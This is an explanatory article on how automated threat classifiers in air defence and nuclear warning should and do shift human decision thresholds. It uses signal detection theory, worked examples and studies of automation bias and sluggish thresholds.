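# How Automated Threat Detection Changes Human Decisions in Military Crises

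## Threat classifiers, alarms and decision thresholds

Automated threat detection uses machines called threat classifiers to sort radar tracks, ships, missile launches or written reports into threats and harmless events. Classifiers work from sensor data or reports, and some add a score to the label. A threat label is called an alarm, and the absence of one is called silence. Classifiers that use fixed rules about speed, course and radio signals have been in service since the 1980s. Newer ones learn their rules from data, and some give their result in prose. In most military uses, a person then decides whether to act.

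A threat classifier's label is meant to change what the person who sees it does. How much it should change that person's decision and how much it does are separate questions. Both are easier to frame using signal detection theory, a mathematical account of yes-or-no decisions on noisy evidence that dates from the 1950s. Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* gives the example of someone on a foggy street at night who half hears footsteps and half sees a figure. These impressions add up to a single quantity, the strength of the evidence that somebody is there. It tends to be higher when somebody is there, but it varies, and an empty street will sometimes produce stronger evidence than an occupied one. The person therefore needs a decision threshold, a level of evidence above which to conclude that somebody is there. In threat detection, this is the strength of evidence a person or machine requires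 before treating something as a threat.

### One track, five thresholds

Suppose two states are in the third day of an armed standoff, and a radar near the border receives a faint echo from something flying low towards an air base. The systems in this example are real.

A radar echo arrives mixed with noise. The receiver samples the returning energy at regular intervals and discards whatever falls below a set threshold, as ODonnell explains in *Detection of Targets in Noise and Pulse Compression Techniques*, a lecture from MIT Lincoln Laboratory. A lower threshold lets the radar pick up fainter aircraft, but also more noise. Because the background changes with weather and terrain, a radar can estimate the noise from the neighbouring sky and set its threshold above that estimate. But the edge of a rain cloud can still cause false detections, and another aircraft close by can raise the threshold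 enough to hide the one of interest.

In this invented example, the echo gets through, software joins it to later echoes to form a track, and the classifier labels the track. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes how two American air-defence systems, the Navy's Aegis and the Army's Patriot, do this. Each can label a track as friend, unknown or hostile from evidence such as its location, its speed and its response to Identification Friend or Foe (IFF), a radio challenge that friendly aircraft answer automatically. The people who wrote the rules decided how much of this evidence must agree before "unknown" becomes "hostile", and they did so well in advance, for conditions they had to imagine. The track in the example gives no IFF reply and keeps heading for the base, so the classifier labels it hostile.

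The operator has perhaps a minute to decide, and the decision depends on the system's mode. In Patriot's semiautomatic mode, the system identifies and ranks threatening tracks, but a person has to fire. In automatic mode, it fires at anything that meets the set parameters unless a person stops it. The operator's threshold is then the amount of doubt needed to stop a launch, rather than the amount of evidence needed to order one. An operator who stays undecided in automatic mode therefore lets the system fire at a track that would have been left alone in semiautomatic mode.

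The operator may also check the label, for example by reading the track's altitude on another display. If the altitude comes from the same radar as the label, the check adds little, because one fault could make both wrong. A shared error is a mistake that appears in two sources because they use the same data, sensor or assumption.

A commander with authority over a wider area sits above the operator. *Counterair Operations*, the U.S. Air Force's doctrine for fighting aircraft and missiles, requires the picture of an object to be accurate enough "to support an engagement decision". It also separates three levels of identification, which are whose side the object is on, what type of platform it is, and its intent. The hostile label in the example establishes only the object's side, at best. An enemy aircraft may be a transport that has lost its way, and the commander has to infer its intent.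 Commanders can also delegate the authority to fire, so an organisation chooses whose threshold for firing applies.

The political leader has already influenced the crews' decisions through the rules of engagement, the standing directives that convey national leaders' intent on when forces may shoot. After the battery has decided whether one object is dangerous, the leader who receives the report must decide whether the other state has begun a war and whether to strike back.

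As a warning moves from the radar to the classifier to a leader, each step passes on less of the evidence, and a mistake has more serious consequences. The radar receiver has a voltage, the classifier has a track with a dozen properties, and the leader may have only a one-word label, which doesn't show whether the track cleared the classifier's threshold easily or barely. A low threshold early in this chain makes sense if the people further up treat the label as a reason to look more closely, since a false detection at the radar takes up only a few seconds of attention. It becomes dangerous when the next person treats the label as a finished judgement. The radar also never reports an object that falls below its threshold, however cautious the leader is.

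### Sensitivity and threshold

Each event a classifier assesses has one of four outcomes. If the event is a real threat, an alarm is a hit and no alarm is a miss. If the event is harmless, an alarm is a false alarm and no alarm is a correct rejection. The hit rate is the share of real threats that raise an alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless events that do. The hit rate alone doesn't show how well a classifier distinguishes threats from harmless events, because a classifier that raises an alarm for every event has a hit rate of 100%.

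Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, works through the case of two people who sort faces they have studied from faces they have not. Their rates, carried over to two imaginary classifiers that each judge 100 threats and 100 harmless tracks, give these counts:

| | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Correct rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 84 | 16 | 16 | 84 |
| Classifier B | 98 | 2 | 50 | 50 |

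On Wixted's analysis, classifiers A and B are equally good at separating threats from harmless events, even though A gets 84% of the tracks right and B only 74%. This ability is called sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", and it doesn't depend on how readily a person or machine labels an event a threat. It is the gap between the average evidence from threats and the average evidence from harmless events, divided by how much the evidence varies from case to case. Both classifiers have a d′ of about 2. B has a lower threshold, so it gets 14 more hits but also 34 more false alarms. An engineer could turn A into B by changing that one setting. Getting B's 98 hits with only A's 16 false alarms would take a better sensor or better use of its data.

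The equality depends on the assumption that evidence from threats and evidence from harmless events follow bell curves of the same width, and Wixted notes that real data often depart from it. The distinction still holds when they do, and it also applies to people. If an operator catches more threats after getting a new machine, the increase alone does not show whether the operator has become better at telling threats from harmless tracks or only quicker to fire.

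Landy derives the decision threshold from how common threats are and how harmful each kind of error is, not from the evidence itself. An observer should demand strong evidence when threats are rare, but accept weak evidence when a miss is far worse than a false alarm. These two considerations often conflict. Landy's example is the airport baggage screener, who almost never meets a bomb but must not let one through. People seem to be poor at choosing a threshold when one possibility is much rarer than the other, according to experimental work from 2007 that Landy cites, and this is the normal situation for anyone watching for an attack.

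### What an alarm is worth and what people do with it

The base rate is how common real threats are among the events being judged, before any alarm. The person at the screen needs to know how likely an alarm is to be real. This probability is called the positive predictive value, and it depends on both the base rate and the classifier. When a classifier is moved from an active front to a quiet border, its hit rate and false-alarm rate may stay the same while most of its alarms become false, because real threats are much rarer there. The likelihood ratio, which does not include the base rate, is how many times more probable a given output is if the threat is real than if it is not.

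Some classifiers attach a confidence score to each label, so their calibration matters. A classifier is well calibrated if its scores match how often the threats prove real, so that about 80% of the tracks scored at 80% are real threats. Such a classifier can still be of little use. One that gave every track the base rate of threats as its score would be perfectly calibrated but couldn't distinguish threats from other tracks.

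Researchers who study alarms distinguish two kinds of trust. Compliance is acting when the machine alarms, and reliance is relaxing when it is silent. An operator can show one without the other, for instance by responding to every alarm but still scanning the sky by eye between alarms because the machine has missed threats before.

People can trust a machine too much or too little. Automation bias is following a machine further than its accuracy or the other evidence warrants. It shows up as errors of commission, where a person acts on a wrong output, and errors of omission, where a person fails to act because no alarm came. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a 1992 flight-simulator experiment in which an automated checklist advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Three quarters of them did so, even though their own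 instruments contradicted the advice, compared with a quarter of those using a traditional checklist.

Jovchevski and colleagues also divide automation bias by what the person knew. In the weak form, the person doesn't look at contrary evidence that was within easy reach. In the strong form, the person sees the contrary evidence and follows the machine anyway. If no contrary evidence was available, they treat the error as bad luck rather than bias. They also exclude errors caused by an unreasonable workload. Under this definition, which is stricter than most, a crew with forty seconds and no second source may shoot down the wrong aircraft without showing automation bias, and the fault then lies with whoever designed the post.

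Algorithm aversion is rejecting a machine's advice when following it would be better. Jovchevski and colleagues point to studies in which people saw an algorithm err and then discounted it, even though it demonstrably outperformed human judgement. An observer has to know how good the machine was under those conditions to call a decision biased or averse, and this is often unknown after a single incident.

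### What a crisis changes

The political scientist Charles Hermann (1969), in *International Crisis as a Situational Variable*, defined a crisis as a situation that threatens decision-makers' high-priority goals, leaves them little time, and takes them by surprise. Brecher and Wilkenfeld (2007), in *International Crisis Behavior Project, 1918-2004*, a dataset of such episodes, keep the threat and the limited time but replace surprise with leaders' belief that military hostilities are highly likely. This change suits the invented radar track because by the third day of a standoff an attack would surprise nobody, even if its timing came as a shock.

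The clearest difference is time. Truman and his advisers took about five days in June 1950 to commit ground troops to Korea and thought the time extremely short. Hermann names the detection of a missile launch as a case that could leave far less. He hypothesized that danger to national goals leads the highest officials to make the decision themselves, and that when they lack time to gather new information, they tend to rely on loose analogies to earlier events and on what they already believe about the other side's hostility. If he is right, officials with only minutes to respond to an alarm will have little new information to weigh it against.

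The consequences of error are also very unequal, and they change along the chain. At the battery, a miss may mean a destroyed air base, and a false alarm may mean the deaths of a planeload of civilians. A leader who acts on a false alarm may start the war that everyone feared. The consequences of a miss for the leader depend on whether the country could still respond after the first blow. Hermann thought that the ability of both superpowers to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack might itself damp the effects of crises, and it does make waiting less dangerous.

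A crisis also raises the expectation of attack. By Landy's logic this should lower the threshold, since threats are more common in a crisis than in peacetime. But no one knows how much more common, and the same expectation can be counted several times. The engineers may have loosened the classifier's rules because of the standoff, the operator is readier to believe a hostile label for the same reason, and the commander who hears of it makes the same allowance again. Short time compounds this, because a missing IFF reply counts for more when there are fewer minutes to look into it. A 1991 Navy training manual, which Kahn and colleagues quote, tells Aegis crews that a missing reply may only mean faulty equipment and that they should get aircraft up to look. If time is short and no correct reply comes, it continues, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy".

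Finally, there are few past cases to learn from. The International Crisis Behavior Project's *Version 16*, a later edition of the same dataset, lists 512 international crises from 1918 to 2021. That is a very small sample for estimating how often an alarm from a given type of sensor, in a given type of standoff, turns out to be real. For many of the most important alarms, there has never been a comparable case in which the threat was real. The only hit rates available may come from test ranges and simulations, and nobody can check a stated confidence against outcomes that have never occurred.

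### Alarm, score or written assessment

A classifier can hand its result to a person in three forms, and each leaves the person a different job.

A yes-or-no alarm has a built-in threshold. Someone other than the recipient set it, using their own judgment of how bad false alarms and missed threats would be. The recipient sees only whether a track crossed the threshold, so a track barely above it looks the same as one far above it.

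A threat score, unlike a simple alarm, can distinguish weak evidence from strong. Wixted notes that people taking a memory test have degrees of confidence because their evidence varies in strength, and that judgements made with high confidence are typically more accurate. If a classifier reports scores such as 60% or 95%, a commander can set one threshold for sending up a fighter and a higher one for launching a missile. This works only if the scores are calibrated. It also requires the commander to choose the thresholds, whereas an alarm comes with one already set.

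Unlike the other two, a written assessment, such as one produced by a language model, can include its sources, a note that the radar and the satellite disagree, and an innocent explanation. It can also be persuasive. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), a comparison of conversational and graphical decision support in industrial tasks, cites earlier studies that associate stronger over-reliance with harder tasks and more elaborate explanations. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) reviews research in which explanations increased over-reliance in some settings but reduced it where checking the machine's output was easy compared with doing the whole task alone. None of this research concerned military warning, but it gives some reason to worry about fluent text in a command post, because a crisis is a hard task in which checking is seldom easy.

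Written assessments are also harder to study than alarms. A researcher can count how often people follow an alarm, but a three-paragraph assessment may contain no single recommendation to accept or refuse. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* therefore measured how willing participants said they were to rely on the system in later tasks. Stated willingness is weaker evidence than behavior, especially when the later task might be a decision to fire.

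The central question for all three forms is how far the machine's output moves a person's threshold for acting, and how far it should. Someone who would have wanted a certain amount of evidence before acting will ask for less from other sources when the machine signals a threat, and for more when it doesn't. Measuring the actual shift requires experiments and incident records. The right shift can be calculated if someone can supply the base rate, the machine's two error rates and the harm a wrong decision would do.

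## How an alarm should change the decision: the mathematics

To work out how much an alarm should change an operator's decision, we start with an operator who has no machine. Each radar track gives this person some amount of evidence, x, that it is a threat. We again assume that the values of x for harmless tracks and for threats follow bell curves of the same width. We measure x in standard deviations, the usual measure of spread, from the average harmless track, so the harmless curve is centred at 0 and the threat curve at d′.

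The operator should fire when holding fire would do more harm on average, which means when

(chance of a threat, given x) × (cost of a miss) > (chance of a harmless track, given x) × (cost of a false alarm)

A false alarm here means firing at a harmless track, and a miss means leaving a threat alone. The loss from either error is how much worse the outcome is than if the operator had made the other choice. The loss from a miss is therefore small if firing would not have stopped the missile anyway.

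Bayes' rule, which revises a probability in the light of evidence, gives the odds of a threat after seeing x. They are the odds beforehand, p/(1 − p), where p is the base rate, multiplied by the likelihood ratio of x. Putting this into the inequality and rearranging leaves a condition on the likelihood ratio alone. The operator should fire when it exceeds

β = [(1 − p) / p] × [cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss]

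For two bell curves of equal width, the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio is d′x − d′²/2. Setting this equal to ln β and solving for x gives the best threshold, as Landy shows:

best threshold = d′/2 + (ln β)/d′

The term d′/2 is the point halfway between the two averages, where a track is equally typical of threats and harmless events. The other term raises the threshold when threats are rare and lowers it when missing one would do serious harm.

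For an operator with a d′ of 2 who considers a miss and a false alarm equally bad, the best threshold is 4.45 on a quiet border, where 1 track in 1,000 is a threat, and 1.69 in a standoff, where 1 in 5 is. In both settings, the threshold falls by 2.3 if a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, and rises by 2.3 if the reverse is true. A battery commander and a head of government who weigh the two errors differently can therefore rightly disagree about whether to act, even when they see the same evidence and agree on the base rate.

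### Two thresholds instead of one

Robinson and Sorkin added the machine in 1985 with their contingent criterion model. Bartlett and McCarley describe the model in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (2017). The machine gives its judgement first, and the person then applies a stricter threshold after silence than after an alarm. The machine's judgement changes the probability of a threat before the person looks at their own evidence, but it doesn't change that evidence.

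An alarm multiplies the odds of a threat by its likelihood ratio, which is the machine's hit rate divided by its false-alarm rate. The new odds take the place of the old ones in the formula for β, so an alarm lowers the best threshold by

ln(hit rate / false-alarm rate) / d′

The likelihood ratio for silence is the machine's miss rate divided by its correct-rejection rate. This ratio is below 1 for any useful machine, so silence lowers the odds of a threat and raises the threshold for acting on other evidence.

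Suppose the machine has a hit rate of 0.95 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05. An alarm then multiplies the odds by 19, and silence divides them by 19. With the same operator and equal costs, the results are:

| | Quiet border (1 in 1,000) | Standoff (1 in 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a threat after an alarm | 1.9% | 83% |
| Chance of a threat after silence | 0.005% | 1.3% |
| Best threshold without the machine | 4.45 | 1.69 |
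| Best threshold after an alarm | 2.98 | 0.22 |
| Best threshold after silence | 5.93 | 3.17 |
| Share of the machine's false alarms the operator acts on | 0.14% | 41% |
| Share of the machine's hits the operator acts on | 16% | 96% |

The alarm lowers the threshold by 1.47 at both the quiet border and the standoff. Moving from the quiet border to the standoff lowers it by 2.76, nearly twice as much, before the machine has produced any output. So a judgement about how tense the situation is can lower the threshold more than an alarm from a very good classifier does.

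In the standoff, an alarm lowers the threshold for firing to just above the level of the average harmless track, so the ideal operator fires on about 41% of the machine's false alarms. This involves no automation bias or mistake in reasoning, because five alarms in six are real and the two errors are equally bad. To tell from one shot at a false alarm whether the crew trusted the machine too much, an investigator would need to know the base rate and how bad each error is, as well as how accurate the machine was.

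On the quiet border, the same operator acts on only about 1 false alarm in 700, but also ignores 84% of the real threats that the machine detects. That looks absurd for an air-defence post, but it follows from the assumption that ignoring a real threat and acting on a false alarm are equally bad. If ignoring a real threat is 100 times as bad, the operator's threshold after an alarm falls to 0.68, and the operator acts on 91% of the real threats that the machine detects and 25% of its false alarms.

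How far a person should move the threshold also depends on that person's own sensitivity, d′. *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (Meyer and Kuchar, 2020) points out that the ideal change in β depends only on the quality of the machine. But the threshold shift is the logarithm of that change divided by d′, so people with poor evidence of their own should move the threshold further. An operator with a d′ of 1 should lower it by 2.94 after an alarm, and in the standoff would act on about 85% of the machine's false alarms. Fog, jamming or a broken display would reduce an operator's d′, and all three are more likely in a war.

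### Why a cautious designer produces mostly false alarms

The machine's designer must also choose a threshold, and the same formula applies. The machine in the example has a d′ of about 3.3, far better than the operator's, and its threshold lies halfway between harmless tracks and threats. On the quiet border, this is the best setting for a designer who thinks a miss is 999 times as bad as a false alarm. Such a designer should want an alarm for any track with at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a threat. Tracks just above that threshold are harmless 999 times in 1,000. Stronger tracks are more likely to be threats, but 98% of all alarms are still false.

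If a more cautious designer raises the hit rate to 0.99 with the same sensor, the false-alarm rate rises to about 0.17. Only 1 alarm in 170 is then real on the quiet border. The likelihood ratio of an alarm drops from 19 to about 6, so the operator should lower the threshold by 0.89 instead of 1.47 after an alarm. Silence becomes more informative, and the operator should now raise the threshold by 2.2 after it, so a machine set to miss almost nothing is more useful for ruling threats out than for identifying them.

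A cautious setting becomes a problem when the designer chooses it without considering the person who receives the alarm. According to *Systems with Human Monitors* (Sorkin and Woods, 1985), designers usually choose the setting that gives the machine the best hit and false-alarm rates, which isn't the best setting for the machine and operator together.

The quiet border shows why. Of a million tracks there, 1,000 are threats, so a post that never fired would make 1,000 errors. If misses and false alarms count equally, the machine alone makes the fewest errors, about 770, when its threshold is high enough that it detects 32% of the threats and raises about 90 false alarms. An ideal operator working with it reduces the errors to about 720. If the machine's threshold is lowered until it detects 56% of the threats and raises about 820 false alarms, it makes about 1,260 errors alone, which is worse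 than never firing, but only about 660 with the operator. The operator can reject most of the extra false alarms but can almost never recover a threat the machine missed, because the operator's threshold for firing is so high when there is no alarm.

Lowering the machine's threshold much further undoes the gain. At the original setting, with 95% of threats detected and 50,000 false alarms, the pair makes about 920 errors. In the standoff, however, the best setting for the machine alone is nearly the same as the best setting for the pair. These calculations assume that the operator gives the fifty-thousandth alarm as much attention as the first. Sorkin and Woods thought designers could make large gains by considering the operator's workload when choosing the setting.

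### What the pair gains

The pair's hit rate combines two kinds of case. When the machine detects a threat, the operator judges it with the lower threshold, and when the machine misses it, the operator judges it with the higher one. *Calculating Optimal d' for Aided Conditions*, a supplement to *Leaving money on the table* (2025), gives the formula:

pair's hit rate = (machine's hit rate) × (operator's hit rate after an alarm) + (1 − machine's hit rate) × (operator's hit rate after silence)

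The pair's false-alarm rate follows in the same way from the operator's and the machine's individual false-alarm rates. Per 1,000 tracks in the standoff, the operator alone makes about 112 errors, the machine alone 50, and the pair 33.

Effective d′ expresses this gain as one number. It is the d′ that a single observer would need to match the pair's hit and false-alarm rates. If the machine's setting suits the pair and the operator uses the ideal thresholds, Meyer and Kuchar find that it is close to

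√(d′ of operator² + d′ of machine² − 0.3 × d′ of operator × d′ of machine)

Without its last term, this expression would give the result for a machine that passed on its full evidence. The last term is roughly what the pair loses because the machine reports only alarm or silence.

Combining an operator with a machine often brings only a small gain. Meyer and Kuchar calculate that an operator and a machine who each have a d′ of 1 can reach about 1.3 together. If the machine's d′ is only 0.5, the same operator can reach just 1.08 with its help. If the machine's d′ is 2, the pair can reach 2.06, so the operator adds almost nothing. In the example, the best possible d′ for the pair is about 3.6, compared with 3.3 for the machine alone.

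Effective d′ can also mislead. On the quiet border, at the original setting, the pair's effective d′ is 2.8, lower than the machine's 3.3, yet the pair makes about 920 errors per million tracks and the machine alone makes about 50,000. A pair with two thresholds doesn't behave like one observer with one threshold, so its effective d′ varies with how readily it fires. It is safer to count the errors and weight them by the harm they do.

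An operator who moves the threshold by the wrong amount can lose all the benefit of the alarm. Meyer and Kuchar varied the size of the shift from far too small to far too large. With too little trust in the machine, the pair performed like the operator alone, and with too much, like the machine alone. Too little trust in a poor machine therefore does almost no harm, while too much can leave the operator worse off than with no machine. With an excellent machine, too little trust does more harm than too much. Experiments on alarms show that real operators usually fall short of the ideal.

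Bartlett and McCarley also describe several strategies cruder than the ideal one. In one, the person keeps their own judgement when the machine agrees with it and in effect flips a coin when it doesn't. In the standoff, this would produce about 81 errors per 1,000 tracks, more than the machine makes alone. It would also make the person more likely to fire after an alarm than after silence. Observing that difference isn't enough to show that the person is using two thresholds, because any tendency to agree with the machine would produce it.

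The ideal operator also loses nothing by considering the machine's output, but a hurried one may. Lehner, Mullin and Cohen (2013), in *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?*, imagine a machine that is right 70% of the time and a user who is right 60% of the time alone. The user can't tell good advice from bad and accepts half of it. After rejecting advice, the user has less time left and is right only 40% of the time. The combined accuracy is 55%, worse than either alone. If the user instead accepts 70% of the correct advice and 30% of the wrong advice, accuracy rises to 66%, better than the user alone but still below the machine. The figures are invented, but they illustrate that a human check is worth its time only if the human has some way of telling when the machine is wrong.

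### How much of the decision is still the person's

A rule that a human must approve every shot doesn't settle how much the human contributes. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a measure based on entropy, which is a measure of unpredictability. Entropy is zero for a decision that always comes out the same way and highest for one that could equally well go either way. If X is the person's decision and Y is the machine's output, the human share is

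H(X given Y) / H(X) = [H(X, Y) − H(Y)] / H(X)

where H is entropy and H(X, Y) is the entropy of the two taken together. The share is the part of the unpredictability in the person's decisions that remains once an observer knows what the machine reported. It is 0 if the person always follows the machine and 1 if the decisions have no connection with the machine's output.

Douer and Meyer apply this to a weapon that classifies objects, where 1 object in 5 is a target and the operator can always overrule the machine. If the machine's d′ is more than twice the operator's, an ideal operator's share falls below 20%, and if it is more than three times as high, the share is close to zero. When both have the same high sensitivity, the share is between 40% and 60%. They conclude that an operator can have formal authority to decide but almost no influence on what happens, so policies requiring a human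 in the loop can mislead.

The human share also depends on the base rate. For the operator and machine in the running example, it is about a fifth in the standoff and about two thirds on the quiet border. It is lower in the standoff because alarms there are usually right and the best policy is usually to follow them, not because the operator is less capable or conscientious. On the quiet border, the operator needs far more evidence than the machine does and constantly overrules it. Douer and Meyer similarly found that giving the human and the machine very different thresholds raised the human share, even when the machine was a much better detector.

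A high share doesn't guarantee good judgement, because an operator who ignored the machine and fired at random would score 100%. The measure also leaves out time. Douer and Meyer's model gives the same share whether the weapon waits for approval or fires unless someone stops it, since the human makes the final decision in both cases. Patriot has both modes, and if the operator runs out of time to decide, it holds fire in the first and fires in the second.

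### When human and machine make the same mistakes

The calculations so far assume that the operator's errors are independent of the machine's. Under this assumption, once we know whether a track is a threat, learning that the machine misclassified it tells us nothing more about how it looks to the operator. Meyer and Kuchar make the same assumption and warn that their estimates of the gain are probably too high, because an operator and a machine often receive related information.

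Where threats are rare, even a small overlap between the machine's errors and the operator's can greatly increase the number of shots at harmless tracks. Suppose that on the quiet border, one in ten of the machine's false alarms comes from a fault that also affects the operator's display and makes a harmless track look exactly like a threat. An operator who doesn't know this keeps the threshold at 2.98 after an alarm. Per million tracks, the number of harmless tracks fired at rises from about 70 to about 880, while the number of real threats fired at stays at about 155. The share of shots aimed at real threats falls from two thirds to 15%. The operator still filters out nearly all of the independent errors, so the shared ones make up most of the tracks fired at.

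An operator who knew about the fault would need evidence from a source that the fault doesn't affect. Stronger evidence from the same display could never raise the chance that the threat was real above about 16%, because the fault produces the same picture as a threat and does so more often than threats appear. In the standoff, the same fault matters much less, raising the share of false alarms that the operator acts on from 41% to 47%.

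Nuclear warning systems rely on this kind of independence. *NC3 Is There a Ghost in the Machine* (2018) summarises a 1987 analysis by Carter, who thought redundant sensors were very unlikely to report falsely at the same time unless they shared a way of failing, in which case the system might defeat itself.

The shape of the curves also matters, and again it matters most where threats are rare. Only about 4 harmless tracks in a million exceed a threshold of 4.45, so few test programmes could check whether a bell curve still fits that far out. Landy mentions the Laplace distribution, which has fatter tails, as a possible description of the evidence people receive. With a d′ of 2 and curves of that shape, the likelihood ratio of the operator's evidence can't exceed about 17. On the quiet border with equal costs, the operator needs a ratio of about 53 even after an alarm. The ideal operator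 would therefore never fire, whereas under the bell curve the same operator fires at 16% of the threats the machine detects. In the standoff, a ratio of about 0.2 is enough, so the change of curve doesn't prevent the operator from acting.

The model also assumes that an alarm leaves the operator's own evidence unchanged. Meyer and Kuchar cite an experiment by Papastavrou and Lehto whose data suggest otherwise. People may look more carefully after an alarm, so the alarm would raise their d′ as well as lower their threshold. Looking more carefully would help with false alarms, but people might also look less carefully when there is no alarm.

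Finally, the formula treats the choice as fire now or never fire. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (Blum and Pate-Cornell, 2015) studies an intelligence analyst who can warn a leader immediately or wait for more signals, some of them correlated with earlier ones. If another radar will have a view of the track in thirty seconds and the battery can still fire then, the threshold for firing now should be higher than the formula gives.

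### A base rate nobody has observed

An air-defence unit might estimate its base rate from past tracks, but a nuclear warning centre can't, because no country has ever suffered a nuclear attack while operating a missile-warning system. If a probability is a frequency in a long series of similar cases, then p has no known value here and the formula can't be used. Setting p to zero would mean that no alarm could ever justify a response, which hardly anyone who maintains a warning system believes.

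The usual answer is to treat probability as a degree of belief. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* applies this approach to the warning system for American nuclear forces, but accepts that the figures may be "fuzzy" because they rest on little evidence. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2024) recommends Bayesian methods where statistics are scarce, drawing instead on expert opinion, models and data from similar situations. *What Are the Odds* (2018) uses assumed starting probabilities and limited data to estimate the chance of nuclear war by three routes. It puts the combined chance quite high, and reports that varying the assumptions doesn't change this conclusion.

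The best point in favour of this reply is that the likelihood ratio doesn't contain the base rate. Two advisers who disagree completely about how likely an attack was before the alarm can still agree that an alarm with a ratio of 19 should multiply each adviser's odds by 19.

But the assumed base rate has a large effect on the decision. For an operator with a d′ of 2, a tenfold error in a small base rate moves the best threshold by 1.15, compared with 1.47 for the alarm itself. A hundredfold error moves it by 2.3. Hellman, who has studied the risk that nuclear deterrence will fail, argues that estimates good to only one or two orders of magnitude can still be useful. That is convincing for judging whether a policy is tolerable over decades, but when an operator must decide what to do about one alarm, an error of that size can affect the decision more than the alarm does.

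The likelihood ratio is also uncertain. There is no historical record for the hit rate in a real attack, though there is one for false alarms. *Appendix and Supplement to "Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear ..."* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) reports that between 1977 and 1983 the United States held from 43 to 255 Missile Display Conferences a year, the lowest level of meeting about a possible attack.

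For their model, Barrett and colleagues needed the probability that leaders would launch in response to a serious but mistaken warning, but they had almost no data for estimating it. For crises they found no relevant cases, so they treated every probability from 0 to 1 as equally plausible, which gives an average of one half. For calm periods they found one case, the Norwegian research rocket that alarmed Russia in 1995. Russia did not launch, and updating the same assumption with that case lowers the average to one third. They rightly present these results as wide ranges and not as findings. The averages alone could be mistaken for measurements.

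Organisations also have to turn a degree of belief into a procedure. Barrett and colleagues quote the nuclear analyst Bruce Blair on how NORAD, the joint American and Canadian warning command, did this. It gave equal weight to infrared satellites, ground radars and strategic intelligence about the other side, and positive signs from any two justified high confidence. In a crisis, strategic intelligence would already be positive, so a single false alarm from either satellites or radars could be enough for high confidence. Under the formula, the threshold should fall as tension rises, but NORAD's procedure gave tension the same weight as a satellite detection, however weak the evidence of tension, and nobody had to state a base rate that others could challenge. In the main paper, *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (2013), Barrett and colleagues assume that the United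 States and Russia each require evidence from both satellites and radars in calm periods but from only one of the two in a crisis.

Leaders who can't supply a base rate can instead work out how likely they must have thought an attack was before the alarm for the alarm to justify acting. If retaliating by mistake and failing to retaliate are equally bad, and the leader has no other evidence, an alarm with a likelihood ratio of 19 justifies retaliating if the leader already thought the chance of attack was above 5%. If retaliating by mistake is 100 times as bad, the leader must have been at least 84% sure of an attack before the alarm.

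## Laboratory and field studies of false alarms and trust

The formula shows how far an alarm should lower a person's threshold for acting. To see how far people actually lower it, Bartlett and McCarley ran three experiments at Flinders University in Australia, with 40, 37 and 36 adults. Participants looked at squares filled with blue and orange dots and decided which colour was more common. The split was only 52% to 48%, and people working alone were right about 84% of the time. On half the trials that counted, an automated aid gave its judgement first. Participants knew the aid was right 93% of the time, and after every trial they learned whether their own answer was correct.

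These conditions were very favourable for using a machine's advice, because both colours were equally common, both kinds of error were equally bad, and the aid's mistakes were unrelated to the participant's. Even so, people working with the aid were right only about 90% of the time, less often than if they had always copied its answer.

Bartlett and McCarley calculated the sensitivity (d′) that each of seven strategies would have achieved, given each person's own sensitivity and the aid's. The table pools the three experiments and compares these values with the d′ that people actually achieved.

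| Strategy | Predicted d′ minus actual d′ |
|---|---|
| Average the two strengths of evidence, giving the more sensitive judge more weight | +1.00 |
| Average the two strengths of evidence equally | +0.92 |
| Use the ideal pair of thresholds, one for each output of the aid | +0.69 |
| Answer "orange" if either the person or the aid judges it orange | +0.46 |
| Always follow whichever of the two is more sensitive | +0.29 |
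| Follow the aid 93% of the time and oneself otherwise | +0.11 |
| Flip a coin whenever the two disagree | −0.27 |

The first two strategies need the aid's evidence as a number. The first and third experiments showed this number beside the colour, and the second did not. The aid raised people's d′ by 0.48 and 0.58 with the number and by 0.55 without it, so participants seem to have ignored the number. Bartlett and McCarley suspect they did so to save effort. The instructions may also have contributed. They explained only that a higher number meant the aid was more likely to be right, and a reading of 2.14 is hard to interpret without knowing the scale.

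Participants shifted their thresholds toward the aid's answer, but only about half as far as was ideal. When the aid's output was orange, they set their threshold for answering "orange" 0.54 below the neutral point, and when it was blue, they set it 0.60 above. The ideal shift was 1.19 in each case. Their results came closest to those of someone who follows the aid 93% of the time, but they weren't using that strategy, since it would have moved their thresholds much further.

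### Sluggish thresholds

Researchers call thresholds sluggish when they move in the right direction but not far enough. Bartlett and McCarley note that people also adjust too little when targets become rarer or when the consequences of one kind of error become worse, whether or not a machine is helping them.

An air-defence operator who adjusts too little to the machine's alarms will hold fire more often than the ideal operator, while one who adjusts too little to a low base rate of threats will fire far too readily. In the standoff from the earlier example, where 1 track in 5 is a threat, an operator who made only half the ideal shift in response to alarms would act on 17% of the machine's false alarms instead of 41%, but would also let more real threats through. The pair would make about 47 errors per 1,000 tracks, compared with 33 for the ideal pair and 50 for the machine alone, so most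 of the benefit of adding a person would be lost. On the quiet border, if an operator without a machine raised the threshold only half as far above the neutral point as the rarity of threats requires, they would fire at about 3,200 harmless tracks per million, compared with about 4 for the ideal operator.

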